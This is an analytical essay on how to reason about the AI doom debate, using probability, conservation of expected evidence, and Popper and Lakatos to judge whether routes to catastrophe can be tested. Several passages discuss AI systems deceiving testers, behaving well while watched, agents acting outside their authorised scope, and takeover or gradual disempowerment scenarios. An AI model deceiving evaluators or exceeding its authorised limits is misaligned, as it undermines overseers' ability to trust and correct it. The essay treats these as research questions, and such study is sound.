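*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, arranges the whole subject as a tree of rival scenarios. Each branch has a probability of happening and a probability of doom if it happens, and raising the probability of one branch lowers that of the others at the same level. At one fork, the danger comes either from a single dominant AI or from several AIs. A critic who shows that no single system will dominate therefore makes the branch with several systems more likely, and the total probability of doom falls only if that branch is safer. The project describes its branches as both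 independent and mutually exclusive. Events that each have some chance of happening can't be both, because learning that one has happened tells you that the other hasn't. Anyone who uses the tree should treat the branches as mutually exclusive and not multiply their survival chances as if they were independent.

The difference affects how to read one of the few surveys on the subject. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) answered questions about particular scenarios. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100 percent of the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else. Since their first year in the field, 69 percent of those who answered had lowered their figure for the scenario most people remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

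That may be a large movement of opinion against the classic argument, but these are shares of an assumed catastrophe, so a share can also shrink because other scenarios came to seem more likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns that respondents may have come to think other scenarios would happen first, without finding fast takeoff less plausible. Suppose a researcher's total probability of catastrophe was 20 percent, and the classic scenario's share of it fell from half to a fifth. If the other scenarios stayed at a combined 10 percentage points, the total is now 12.5 percent. If they rose to 16 points, the total is still 20 percent. The survey asked only about shares, so it can't show whether these researchers became less worried overall.

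### Evidence has to count in both directions

In the example with a 30 percent total, refuting fast takeoff lowered the total to 20 percent, and confirming it would have raised the total to 40 percent. The two results were equally likely, so the possible totals average to the 30 percent the advocate began with.

They have to. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule, which also goes by the names "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations". If H is a hypothesis and E is something one might observe,

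P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

A person's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky, the advocate whom critics most often accuse of ignoring contrary evidence, named this rule "conservation of expected evidence". It implies that if refuting one route to catastrophe would not lower someone's total confidence in catastrophe, confirming that route should not raise it. An advocate who says that slow takeoff would be just as dangerous can't treat the next sudden jump in AI ability as a reason for more alarm about takeoff speed.

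In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described people breaking the rule. If an accused woman had led a wicked life, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she had led a good one, they took that as proof too, reasoning that witches try to seem virtuous.

An advocate can do something similar with AI. Suppose the advocate puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and a system about to be tested has a 40 percent chance of deceiving its testers. If it deceives them, the advocate will go up to 30 percent. If it doesn't, the advocate plans to stay at 20, because a clever system would hide its aims. Weighted by the chance of each result, those two figures average 24 percent, so the plan is inconsistent with starting at 20. The advocate must either say 24 now or agree to come down to about 13 if the system doesn't deceive its testers.

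An advocate who had expected only a 5 percent chance of catching the system could reasonably stay close to 20 after a clean test, because the sum then requires a fall to just 19.5. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that people can often predict the direction in which their beliefs will move, as long as a small likely change balances a large unlikely one. Somebody who believes a universal law should expect to grow slightly more confident every day, because on any day a counterexample could destroy the belief. But an advocate can't call deception very likely, raise the estimate a lot when it appears, and treat its absence as uninformative.

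Yudkowsky described learning more about a subject and realising he should have predicted that "learning almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction". *Understanding Eliezer's “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* asks whether this violates conservation of expected evidence. The remark seems consistent with that rule if it describes an earlier mistake, because someone who could have foreseen the direction should already have moved that way. An advocate would break the rule by predicting that future facts will move their estimate in one direction while leaving the present estimate unchanged.

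Sceptics can break the rule as well. In 2023, Carlsmith described people who had not been worried about misaligned AI but became much more worried when a better system such as GPT-4 came out. That is sensible if the progress surprised them. But someone who already expects better systems, and expects to be worried when they arrive, should be more worried now.

If a person thinks a risk has a 10 percent chance of ending badly, there is a 90 percent chance that they would become less worried if researchers settled the question. Garfinkel used this to suggest that people may worry so much about misaligned AI mainly because it is hard to analyse, while worries about easier subjects have had a chance to shrink. He still thought it coherent to stay more worried about AI, since clarity might also make the danger look much worse. His point gives advocates an innocent explanation for keeping the same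 overall estimate of the risk for years, because they may have learned little that would change it. An advocate who admits that critics have refuted a major route to catastrophe cannot use this explanation, because the refutation is new information.

The rule also applies to criticism. *The failure of counter-arguments argument* suggests that a person who can't assess an argument such as Yudkowsky's on AI risk should believe it more if experts have repeatedly tried and failed to refute it. In the earlier example, a listener's confidence rose from 20 to 43 percent on learning that the claim had survived. By the same figures, it should have fallen from 20 to about 3 percent if the criticism had succeeded. An advocate who cites the critics' failures as support has to accept a similar fall when a critic succeeds.

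### Partial refutations

Critics usually give an argument that a route is very unlikely, rather than a proof that it is impossible, and the argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), using scientists' calculations of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. They argue that an expert's calculated probability of a disaster is the probability given that the calculation contains no mistake. If the chance of a mistake is much higher than the calculated chance of disaster, the estimate is suspect.

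Suppose fast takeoff stood at 10 percent, and a critic's argument, if sound, would reduce it to 0.1 percent. A listener who thinks there is one chance in ten that the argument is flawed, and who would go back to 10 percent in that case, should now say

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 percent.

With misuse and gradual erosion still at 5 percent each, the total falls from 18.8 to 10.7 percent. It would have fallen to 9.75 percent if the critic had proved the route impossible. If the listener thinks the critic's argument has only an even chance of being sound, the estimate for fast takeoff drops to about 5 percent and the total to 14.3 percent.

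A critic who claims to have shown that a route has a one-in-a-million chance should therefore expect some resistance, since hardly any argument about future technology is that reliable. But an advocate can't keep the whole 10 percent just because the rebuttal might be mistaken. A rebuttal with a nine-in-ten chance of being sound should reduce the route's probability by about nine tenths, to roughly 1 percent. The advocate's argument for the route may also contain a mistake, and the 10 percent should already have allowed for that.

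### A premise that several routes share

A rebuttal should lower confidence more when it refutes a premise that several routes depend on. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that misalignment turns out to be a serious problem. If it does, a fast takeover has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and a gradual loss of control to misaligned systems has a 10 percent chance. If it doesn't, neither can happen. Misuse has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe in either case. The routes' individual chances are still 10, 5 and 5 percent, as before.

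The total is now 31.6 percent if misalignment is a serious problem and 5 percent if it isn't, which averages 18.3 percent when each is equally likely. A critic who shows only that takeoff will be slow lowers it to 9.75 percent. A critic who shows that developers can reliably give AI systems the right aims lowers it to 5 percent, the risk from misuse alone. Even evidence that halves the chance of serious misalignment, from 50 to 25 percent, lowers the total to below 12 percent.

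An advocate who loses an argument about misalignment and switches to another scenario that also requires misalignment must lower the probability they give that scenario too.

Critics can overestimate how widely a premise applies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses an argument that human frailty is the real danger, so doomsday scenarios need few significant extra resources. The paper replies that human frailty is a necessary condition of some AI risks, but less clearly of all of them. A critic could insist that every counterexample involves frailty somewhere, perhaps by tracing the decisions back far enough. But then every harm from any technology would count as human frailty, and the premise would be too broad to refute. Showing that laboratories manage their staff well would address only one kind of frailty.

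### A route that appears after the rebuttal

Sometimes an advocate answers a rebuttal with a route that nobody had mentioned. The usual rules for revising probabilities are hard to apply here, because they assume that the full list of possibilities was there from the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose adding a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something not yet on the list". When somebody thinks of a new theory, the catch-all is split into that theory and a new catch-all, and the old theories keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

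An advocate can use this approach if their original total included some probability for unnamed routes. Suppose it included four percentage points for "some other route". A new route can take some or all of those points, but they were already in the total, so naming it can't make up for the probability lost when the critic refuted the earlier route. If the advocate gives the new route four points and still keeps four for "other", the total rises, and the advocate needs a reason for the increase.

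Many researchers reserve some probability for scenarios outside the standard list. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the category for other scenarios had the highest median share, 20 percent, against 10 to 12.5 percent for each named scenario. Some respondents described these other scenarios, most of which had no public write-up, so an advocate may already have had in mind a route that the critic has never seen. But if the total probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, a fifth of that is only four percentage points, which is too little to cover many new routes.

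If there was no reserve, the earlier total was too low. If the advocate with routes at 10, 5 and 5 percent loses the first and then thinks of a new independent route, the total returns to 18.8 percent only if the new route has a probability of 10 percent. If nothing in the world has changed, the new route had that same probability before the debate, so the advocate should have started at 26.9 percent. An advocate who says 18.8 percent both times implies that the first estimate missed a danger as large as the one the critic removed, and should admit to listeners that the first figure was wrong.

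A less convenient estimate for the new route would be easier to believe. If the new route deserves 5 percent, the corrected total is 22.8 percent before the rebuttal and 14.3 percent after it, so the advocate would have to revise the old total upwards and still report a fall.

### The switch as evidence about the arguer

Listeners can also learn something about an arguer from a switch. Suppose a biased arguer, who would defend the conclusion whatever happened, offers a new route after 90 percent of rebuttals, while a careful arguer, who offers one only when they have another good reason, does so after 50 percent. Seeing a switch then favours bias by 1.8 to 1. A listener who thought bias and care equally likely should now put the probability of bias at 64 percent, and one who started at 20 percent should raise it to 31 percent.

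Switching scenarios once is weak evidence of bias, because careful people with several reasons will also mention them. Dai made a similar point about a whole field in his discussion with Ngo of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Three switches in a row favour bias by less than the product of three separate tests (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or almost 6 to 1), because the switches are not independent. A careful advocate who really has four reasons will switch three times, so the later switches are less surprising after the first.

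Whether advocates lower their overall estimate after a successful rebuttal is usually better evidence of bias than whether they switch scenarios. If biased advocates fail to lower it after 80 percent of successful rebuttals and careful ones after 20 percent, an unchanged estimate is four times as likely to come from a given advocate if that advocate is biased. The ratio is smaller when the scenarios are rivals, because refuting one may make the others more likely and give a careful advocate good reason to keep the same estimate.

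Even strong evidence that an advocate is biased doesn't settle how much weight to give their new route. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes its writer's old habit of ignoring arguments from anyone who had decided on the conclusion first. The writer came to think this absurd, because it would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof if the mathematician had only ever looked for proofs on one side. The better policy is to estimate how good a case to expect from someone who picks only favourable evidence, and compare it with the case they make. The listener should become more confident in the conclusion if the case is better than expected, and less confident if it is worse.

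An argument for catastrophe can therefore be a reason to worry less. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* reaches the same result with a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and someone has removed some of the points before the listener sees them. Suppose a listener thinks catastrophe is 20 percent likely. The listener also thinks a determined advocate has an 80 percent chance of having a strong second route if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. A strong second route should raise the listener's estimate of catastrophe to 40 percent. A feeble one should lower it to about 7 percent, because an advocate with a better route would have used it.

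That inference works only if the advocate chose the best route. In a live debate, people often say whatever comes to mind or is easiest to explain, so listeners should ask whether there is a better route before lowering their confidence in the claim that much.

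## Can a claim that rests on many routes be tested?

Listeners can revise an estimate only after seeing evidence that was more likely on one view than on another. The claim that at least one route leads to catastrophe is hard to test this way, because the failure of any single route doesn't contradict it. Popper's account of falsifiability explains this difficulty and suggests what an advocate could add to make the claim easier to test.

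### Ravens and routes

Popper contrasted universal statements, such as "all ravens are black", with existential ones, such as "there are white ravens". A single white raven would refute the universal statement and prove the existential one. But no number of black ravens can refute the existential statement, because nobody can search all of space and time for a white one. Popper therefore classed bare existential statements as metaphysical rather than scientific. Some of his contemporaries thought a statement has meaning only if it can in principle be verified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one of his objections to this view was that it makes statements like "unicorns exist" scientific.

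"There is a route by which AI leads to catastrophe" is also an existential statement. A critic who refutes fast takeoff, misuse and gradual erosion has ruled out three routes, but an advocate can always say that there may be a fourth. A flat denial that any such route exists is universal, so a single catastrophe would refute it. By Popper's criterion the denial is the more scientific position, but only because a catastrophe would prove it wrong. That is a good reason not to use the criterion to decide which side to believe. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* objects more generally that evidence supports theories in rich and complicated ways, which the criterion replaces with one easy test for separating good proposals from bad.

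Popper knew that scientists make existential claims, and he discussed one of them, that hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, exists. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so they knew what to look for. An existential claim that is untestable by itself can therefore become testable as part of a theory. The claim that AI will go wrong somehow is like the claim that element 72 exists somewhere. The claim that training gives systems aims their makers did not intend is closer to Bohr's theory, because it implies something about how today's systems behave.

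Adding routes also reduces a claim's content. Popper compared "all planets move in circles" with "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the second statement also refutes the first, but many orbits refute only the first. The first statement therefore rules out more, which in Popper's terms gives it more empirical content, and it is logically less probable for the same reason. Changing "misuse will cause a catastrophe" to "misuse or fast takeoff will cause a catastrophe" is similar to moving from circles to ellipses. Every added route makes the claim both more probable and less informative. Advocates emphasise the gain in probability, and critics emphasise the loss of content.

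Popper thought that whether a theory is testable depends on how its supporters treat it as well as on its logic, because people can save any theory from any result by adding an assumption, changing a definition or calling the experimenter a liar. He allowed new assumptions only if they made the theory rule out more than before. His example of a bad one was the proposal by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which he thought had no testable consequences and merely restored agreement with an experiment that had contradicted the theory. He later admitted that the proposal did have testable consequences, though it was less testable than Einstein's theory of relativity. Since Popper misjudged his own example, critics should look carefully at a revised route before calling the revision empty.

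### What a date or a number adds

A thousand heads in a row would not refute the claim that tails will eventually follow every toss of heads, because tails could still come later. A few minutes of tossing would refute the claim that tails always comes on the next toss. Popper attributed the difference to the first claim's lack of a time limit. Dung's claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 has a deadline, so it is falsifiable, even if most of the people now arguing about it will not live to see the result.

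Without a deadline, almost any danger becomes nearly certain. A risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to a 99.3 percent chance of disaster over 5,000 years. Popper complained about a similar argument in physics, that the universe will almost certainly return to an ordered state by chance if one waits long enough. He thought such reasoning would let people expect anything they liked. The same problem arises when an advocate says only that AI will eventually ruin us.

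Putting a probability on the claim does not make it much easier to test. Popper argued that no finite set of observations can strictly contradict a probability, since even a fair coin could come up heads a hundred times in a row. Scientists do reject probability estimates in practice, which he explained as a decision to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. They give up an estimate when they can reproduce large deviations from it at will, but nobody can do that for an estimate of AI catastrophe, because the history of AI cannot be rerun.

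A claim that gives a probability and a deadline can be tested, but the severity of the test depends on the probability. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2, 20 and 90 percent, and no catastrophe has happened by then. They had given that outcome chances of 98, 80 and 10 percent, so it favours the first person over the third by almost 10 to 1, but over the second by only about 1.2 to 1. It would therefore count heavily against the person who said 90 percent and barely against the one who said 20 percent. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

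The years before the deadline can also provide some evidence. If the advocate spreads the 20 percent evenly over the 25 years to 2050, the estimate should fall to about 13 percent after ten quiet years, because two fifths of the danger has passed. Another advocate might expect nearly all the danger in the last five years, when systems are most capable, and could stay close to 20 percent until then. That is reasonable only if the advocate explained it at the start.

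One participant in the exchange with Barnett defended Yudkowsky's view that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, using the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when the atom will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. The example is a good one, but physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of such atoms decay. Another participant observed that people who forecast the climate of 2100 almost always say something about 2040 and 2070 as well.

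### Equally untestable?

Barnett's complaint that MIRI makes too few predictions was a reply to the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published that May. The strategy aimed to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. MIRI said it was not focusing on demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, partly because it thought the capabilities that worried it most "can't really be shown in a demo" until it is too late. It did support other groups that demonstrate intermediate or precursor capabilities, so it accepts that people can learn something about the danger in advance.

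Participants in the discussion under the strategy disputed what "unfalsifiable" means. One, frustrated by the complaint against MIRI, argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If one theory predicts catastrophe and another predicts a happy ending, but they agree about everything until then, no early observation can tell them apart. Calling only one of them unfalsifiable is then unfair, because neither can be tested against the other.

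Another participant disagreed and gave three theories about the colour of the sky. The first implies that the sky is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Observation can contradict the first two but not the third. By the standard definition, a theory is falsifiable if some empirical test could logically contradict it, so the third theory is worse than the other two regardless of what it is compared with. This participant thought Barnett had used the word in this standard sense.

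The defender of the relational view replied that the standard definition is too strict, because strictly speaking no experience could contradict even the leading theories in cosmology. Those theories allow a tiny chance that an observer is a random fluctuation with false memories, in which case almost any experience is possible. In practice, scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one contradiction, but gradually lose confidence in it as it does worse than its rivals. The second participant answered that cosmologists assume they are not random fluctuations, and that with this assumption their theories do rule things out. The second participant added that a theory is harder to contradict if it allows everything its rivals allow and more.

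Both participants are partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a vague theory gives two possible results equal chances, while a bold one gives the first result 90 percent. If the first result occurs, it favours the bold theory by 1.8 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.5). Ten independent successes favour it by more than 350 to 1, even though nothing has contradicted the vague theory. The second participant is therefore right that a theory is penalised for permitting everything. But the penalty depends on a rival that made bolder predictions and got them right. If the bold theory is wrong, each failed prediction favours the vague one by 5 to 1, and if the rival is equally vague, neither gains. A critic who calls a prediction of doom untestable should therefore say what they expect to see instead.

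The frustrated participant also complained about critics' behavior. By this account, MIRI said years ago that AI as capable as humans was coming and would kill everyone, and most people denied both claims. As evidence accumulated, they accepted that such AI was coming, still denied that it would kill everyone, and then dismissed MIRI's view as unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair against anyone who did this. MIRI deserves credit for its early prediction of powerful AI, which was risky when most people rejected it. But as a critic in another discussion pointed out, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected powerful AI, so the prediction can't show that MIRI is right where the two disagree.

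The participant who defended the standard definition tried to check MIRI's record, starting with its first blog post, from 2007, to avoid choosing a convenient example. Its thesis was that intelligence is powerful. The participant extracted several predictions from it, including that an AI can get money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The participant thought the predictions had held up very well but were unfalsifiable. An uncharismatic chatbot in 2025 would not have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic. These predictions are white ravens again, since each is about what some AI could do, with no particular AI or date specified. The participant admitted that one post doesn't establish Barnett's complaint about MIRI as a whole.

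Someone in the original discussion pointed out that conservation of expected evidence poses a problem for both sides. MIRI seemed to have become more confident over the years. If evidence was the reason, the opposite evidence would have had to lower its confidence, so its theory was testable all along. If the theory predicts nothing before the catastrophe, then nothing so far, including language models, should have made its supporters more confident.

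### Untestable and false

People sometimes reject a claim because they can't test it. In a separate online discussion, someone collecting examples of where this goes wrong asked when "unfalsifiable" implies "false". Strictly speaking, it never does, as the participants agreed. One of them distinguished claims that nobody could test even in principle, which may be empty, from claims that are merely hard to check, which can easily be both true and important. The questioner then asked instead whether being untestable is evidence against a claim. They thought it often was, and that treating it as evidence helps guard against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking.

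Someone else objected that this rule must be wrong at least half the time, because if a claim is untestable, so is its denial, and the rule would count against both. But an unfalsifiable claim can have a falsifiable denial. In Popper's raven example, "there are white ravens" is unfalsifiable, but finding one white raven would falsify "there are no white ravens." The objection works only for claims that nobody can check either way, such as the claim that a superintelligent system that nobody ever builds would have been friendly.

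The most useful suggestion was to be suspicious when somebody is highly confident of a claim that nobody can check in practice. Someone who gives an uncheckable danger a 10 percent chance of being real is mostly admitting ignorance, but someone who says 95 percent claims to know something, and listeners can reasonably ask how. MIRI's position comes close to the suspect case, because Barnett attributed estimates above 80 percent to several people there and MIRI says the decisive evidence will come too late.

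The same participant gave two reasons for the lack of predictions. People fear an AI disaster because they don't understand how AI systems will work, so they can't predict much about them. The systems are also dangerous partly because they may give no warning. Both points are plausible, but this kind of ignorance seems to support a middling estimate of the risk better than a very high one. Soares would answer that survival requires many things to go right, so ignorance makes failure likely. He may be correct, but people can partly learn how many things have to go right by studying weaker systems.

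Another critic argued from history that people who believed prophets of doom without demanding any other successful predictions would have sold their possessions many times over. A defender responded that one can take a warning seriously without acting on it fully. After scientists learned that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid for a search of the sky rather than moving everyone underground, and the results gave people less reason to worry. On this view, an untested warning is a reason to pay for tests, which is hard to dispute where the tests are cheap. The routes to AI catastrophe differ greatly in whether such tests exist.

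### Fast takeoff

A fast takeoff would need AI to speed up research on AI, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose a system's ability doubles in the first twelve months. If each doubling then takes four fifths as long as the one before, five doublings take about 40 months, and in theory any number of doublings would take less than five years. If each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, five take more than eight years. The two cases are identical for the first year, and their second doublings arrive only about five months apart. The way to test this route is therefore to track whether the time between improvements keeps shrinking, rather than how impressive the latest system is.

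Developers have begun to publish figures on AI's contribution to research, the first part of this process. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Both companies were measuring their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

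These figures are evidence for fast takeoff over the view that AI would contribute little to AI research for decades, but not much evidence for it over a slower takeoff, because people who expect a slow takeoff also expect AI to help with research. The size of the contribution matters too. If the percentages measure time, and AI did 26 percent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). At 95 percent, it would go twenty times as fast. Experiments on large numbers of chips may be part of the remaining work, however good the AI becomes.

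The route can therefore be tested in the near future, and both sides should accept the test before they know the result. If AI does nearly all of the research and systems still improve at about the old rate, advocates of fast takeoff should lose most of their confidence in it. Critics who argue that slow chips and experiments will hold back progress should lose confidence in that objection if the intervals between improvements keep shrinking.

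### Misuse

Researchers can test part of the misuse route directly by giving some people access to AI and checking whether they do better at a relevant task than people without it. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory biology. On the main endpoint, 5.2 percent of those with AI succeeded, against 6.6 percent of those without it.

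The trial could have supported the advocate who said that a small group could use AI to design a pathogen, but its result better fits the critic's reply that having a recipe is a long way from running a laboratory. If the two groups were about the same size, though, the percentages represent only about four people in one and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, to roughly ten people, a trial this small could easily have failed to distinguish the improvement from luck. The result is evidence that those models didn't give novices a very large benefit, but it can't exclude a moderate one, and the trial didn't test later models.

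Developers' later assessments point somewhat the other way, though they concern different people. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer's judgements about its own product carry less weight than a randomised trial, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

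An advocate who used to warn about lone amateurs could respond to the trial by warning about well-funded groups instead. That would change the route, or at least the branch, and the advocate should also lower their estimate of the risk from amateurs. Well-funded groups are also far rarer than amateurs, and they had other ways to get expert help before AI. A larger trial with current models, run on people with some training, would show whether the new warning has better support than the old one. If several such trials found no benefit, biological misuse would look much less likely.

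Even a clear benefit would leave most of the route untested. Somebody who succeeds at a laboratory task has not made a weapon, and a weapon that kills many people is unlikely to kill everyone. Nobody can run an experiment on those later steps, so evidence about them has to come from sources such as the history of attacks and epidemics.

### Misaligned systems

Both the fast and the slower takeover scenarios assume that AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend. If so, some weaker systems should also pursue unintended aims. Barnett and colleagues asked for predictions about such systems, and since then there has been more evidence to debate. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents had acted outside the scope their developer had authorised.

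Advocates can reasonably say that they warned about this behaviour. The developer did not want it and had strong reasons to prevent it, yet it happened, so anyone who thought training already gives systems reliably safe aims should be less sure. The systems involved also understand instructions well, which fits the advocates' view that poor understanding was never the main problem.

Critics can also cite the episode in their favour. People discovered the behaviour and reported it, as critics who expect trial and correction would predict. The theory of alien drives requires something like a lasting drive for power, but a system that oversteps its limits while pursuing a task may instead have badly specified instructions. On that reading, the episode is a serious engineering fault but little evidence of whether a more capable system would try to take over.

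The two readings make different predictions. If misbehaviour comes from faults that engineers can find and fix, it should become rarer per task as systems improve and developers learn. If capable systems tend to acquire unintended aims that training only partly removes, it should persist or grow, and appear in situations where nobody rewarded it. Researchers could compare rates across several generations of systems, provided they kept the tests and the amount of supervision similar. Counting incidents would be misleading, because companies keep giving more agents more work.

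Better counting won't remove the difficulty that a capable enough system might behave well because it knows people are testing it. Clean results would therefore mean less as systems improve. Advocates who make this point still have to count good and bad results consistently, as in the earlier example of the deception test. Researchers might eventually make the problem easier by examining what goes on inside a system as well as its behaviour.

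Sceptics also have to make claims that could be proved wrong. Someone who says that present incidents are ordinary faults should say how many generations of AI systems with more serious faults would change their mind. Otherwise, the claim that people will fix the faults is as hard to test as anything the advocates have offered.

### Gradual erosion

The erosion scenario starts with AI taking over work that people do now, so employment figures are a natural place to look for evidence. In an August 2026 update to their work on this, titled "No Widespread Displacement" in its opening words, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22 to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

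An advocate might see the gap for young workers as the start of the process, while a critic can cite the first words of the paper's title. Neither point does much to settle the question, because young people in exposed jobs would be doing worse whether this was the beginning of a permanent loss of human influence or an ordinary adjustment to a new technology, after which they would find other work. Earlier machines displaced many workers without making people politically powerless. The finding supports an early step in the route, that AI already affects who gets hired, but most critics don't deny that step.

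*Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts depend on three steps: people lose their economic importance, governments and companies stop responding to them as a result, and the loss becomes permanent. A study of job losses can test only the start of this sequence. To test the second step, researchers would need to look at places or industries where AI already does most of the work, and ask whether people there have less say over wages, taxes and laws than similar people elsewhere. Countries that rely on oil income might offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on ordinary workers for revenue, though they differ from other countries in many other ways.

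It is hard to name a finding that would count strongly against this route. If employment were high in 2030, an advocate could say that AI was not yet good enough. Mass unemployment with generous public support would be harder to explain, since people would have lost their jobs and kept their incomes, but an advocate could answer that the support depends on the goodwill of those who control the machines. Each answer is sensible by itself, but together they make the route almost as hard to refute as the claim, in Popper's example, that an endless series of coin tosses will include tails, since tails could always come later.

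Advocates could fix this by committing to an order of events and rough dates. They might say that once AI can do most paid work more cheaply than people, the share of income going to workers should fall steeply within ten years, and governments should become noticeably less responsive to voters within twenty. If AI reached that level and people kept both their incomes and their political influence for the next twenty years, the route would have failed a fair test. The dates would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would still give critics something to check.

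### How far the testing has gone

The only randomised experiment among these results tested misuse, and it gave little support to the claim about novices, though the models it used are now old. Fast takeoff has passed an early test that it could have failed, since AI does contribute to AI research, but its distinctive prediction of ever shorter intervals between improvements is still unresolved. The idea that systems acquire unintended aims has also held up in some tests. The step from unintended aims to a takeover has not been tested in a comparable way, and part of it may be impossible to test safely. Observations so far have hardly tested gradual erosion, because its early signs look so much like ordinary economic change.

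The overall claim is no more testable than the routes it rests on. An advocate who wants credit for a testable claim therefore has to give each route a probability in advance and say which results would change that probability.

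## How can one tell a robust case from moving goalposts?

Few advocates have given each route to catastrophe a probability in advance, so a listener usually has to judge a switch between scenarios by what the advocate wrote before and after it. The switch alone is weak evidence of evasion, because scientists also change their theories when the evidence goes against them.

### Why scientists protect their theories

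When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and observers then found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. He defended Newton's laws in the same way both times, so defending a theory this way can't be what distinguishes bad science from good.

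The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such stubbornness was normal. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described Newton's physics as a research programme with a "hard core", the three laws of motion and the law of gravity, which its supporters refused to give up. Around this was a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as which planets exist and how the atmosphere bends light. A failed prediction shows that at least one of these laws or assumptions is false, but not which one, and Newtonians looked for the mistake in the belt.

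Lakatos still wanted to tell good programmes from bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if each new version predicts surprising facts that earlier versions and rival programmes do not, and if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict when a comet would return. By Lakatos's account, Marxists predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial society. When neither happened, they added explanations that fitted the failures but predicted nothing new.

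In Lakatos's terms, the claim that AI catastrophe is a serious prospect resembles a hard core, and the routes to it resemble the protective belt. An advocate who keeps the conclusion and replaces a route is doing roughly what Newtonians did. But Newtonians could justify their stubbornness with a long run of precise predictions, and advocates of AI catastrophe have no comparable record. Lakatos would probably have given them some time, since he thought young programmes could take decades to produce results. He even thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its supporters kept its record public.

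In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, Boudry (2013) calls a revision ad hoc if it explains away a particular failure without adding anything else, such as a new prediction. It is more suspect if it could excuse any failure, or if people forget about it whenever things go well. One of his examples is an astrologer who makes predictions from birth dates and, when one fails, says that the stars at the moment of conception matter too. Hardly anyone knows that moment, so the excuse is always available, and the astrologer doesn't mention it after a success.

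Boudry does not condemn a revision just because somebody wanted to save a theory, since even a scientist desperate to do so may propose something true. The desire is a reason to look for other grounds for the revision, and a serious objection only if there are none.

Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011) draws on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman about ways of protecting beliefs from criticism. An "immunizing strategy" is an argument that people bring in from outside to shield a theory, while an "epistemic defense mechanism" is a feature of the theory itself that has the same effect. One can turn into the other. For example, parapsychologists have explained failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers suppress psychic powers, and some now treat the elusiveness of these powers as a central part of the theory.

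The idea that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win has a similar structure, because it explains in advance why nobody has seen the danger. The idea could still be true, since human traitors also hide their intentions, but advocates who rely on it need evidence other than the AI's good behaviour. Boudry adds that such defences can arise without anyone planning them. Listeners can therefore examine a switch between routes to catastrophe without deciding whether the advocate is honest.

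### Six tests

One test is whether anyone proposed the second route before critics rebutted the first. An early date is good evidence against evasion, because it is hard to invent an escape from an objection before hearing it. A late date is much weaker evidence for evasion, because a sound hypothesis can also be a response to a problem. Astronomers proposed Neptune only after Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit. Even an early date may be worthless as evidence if the literature is so large that it contains every scenario. Similarly, Boudry describes horoscopes whose predictions are open to so many readings that some are bound to fit later events. A listener should therefore also check that somebody gave the second route real weight at the time and did not merely mention it.

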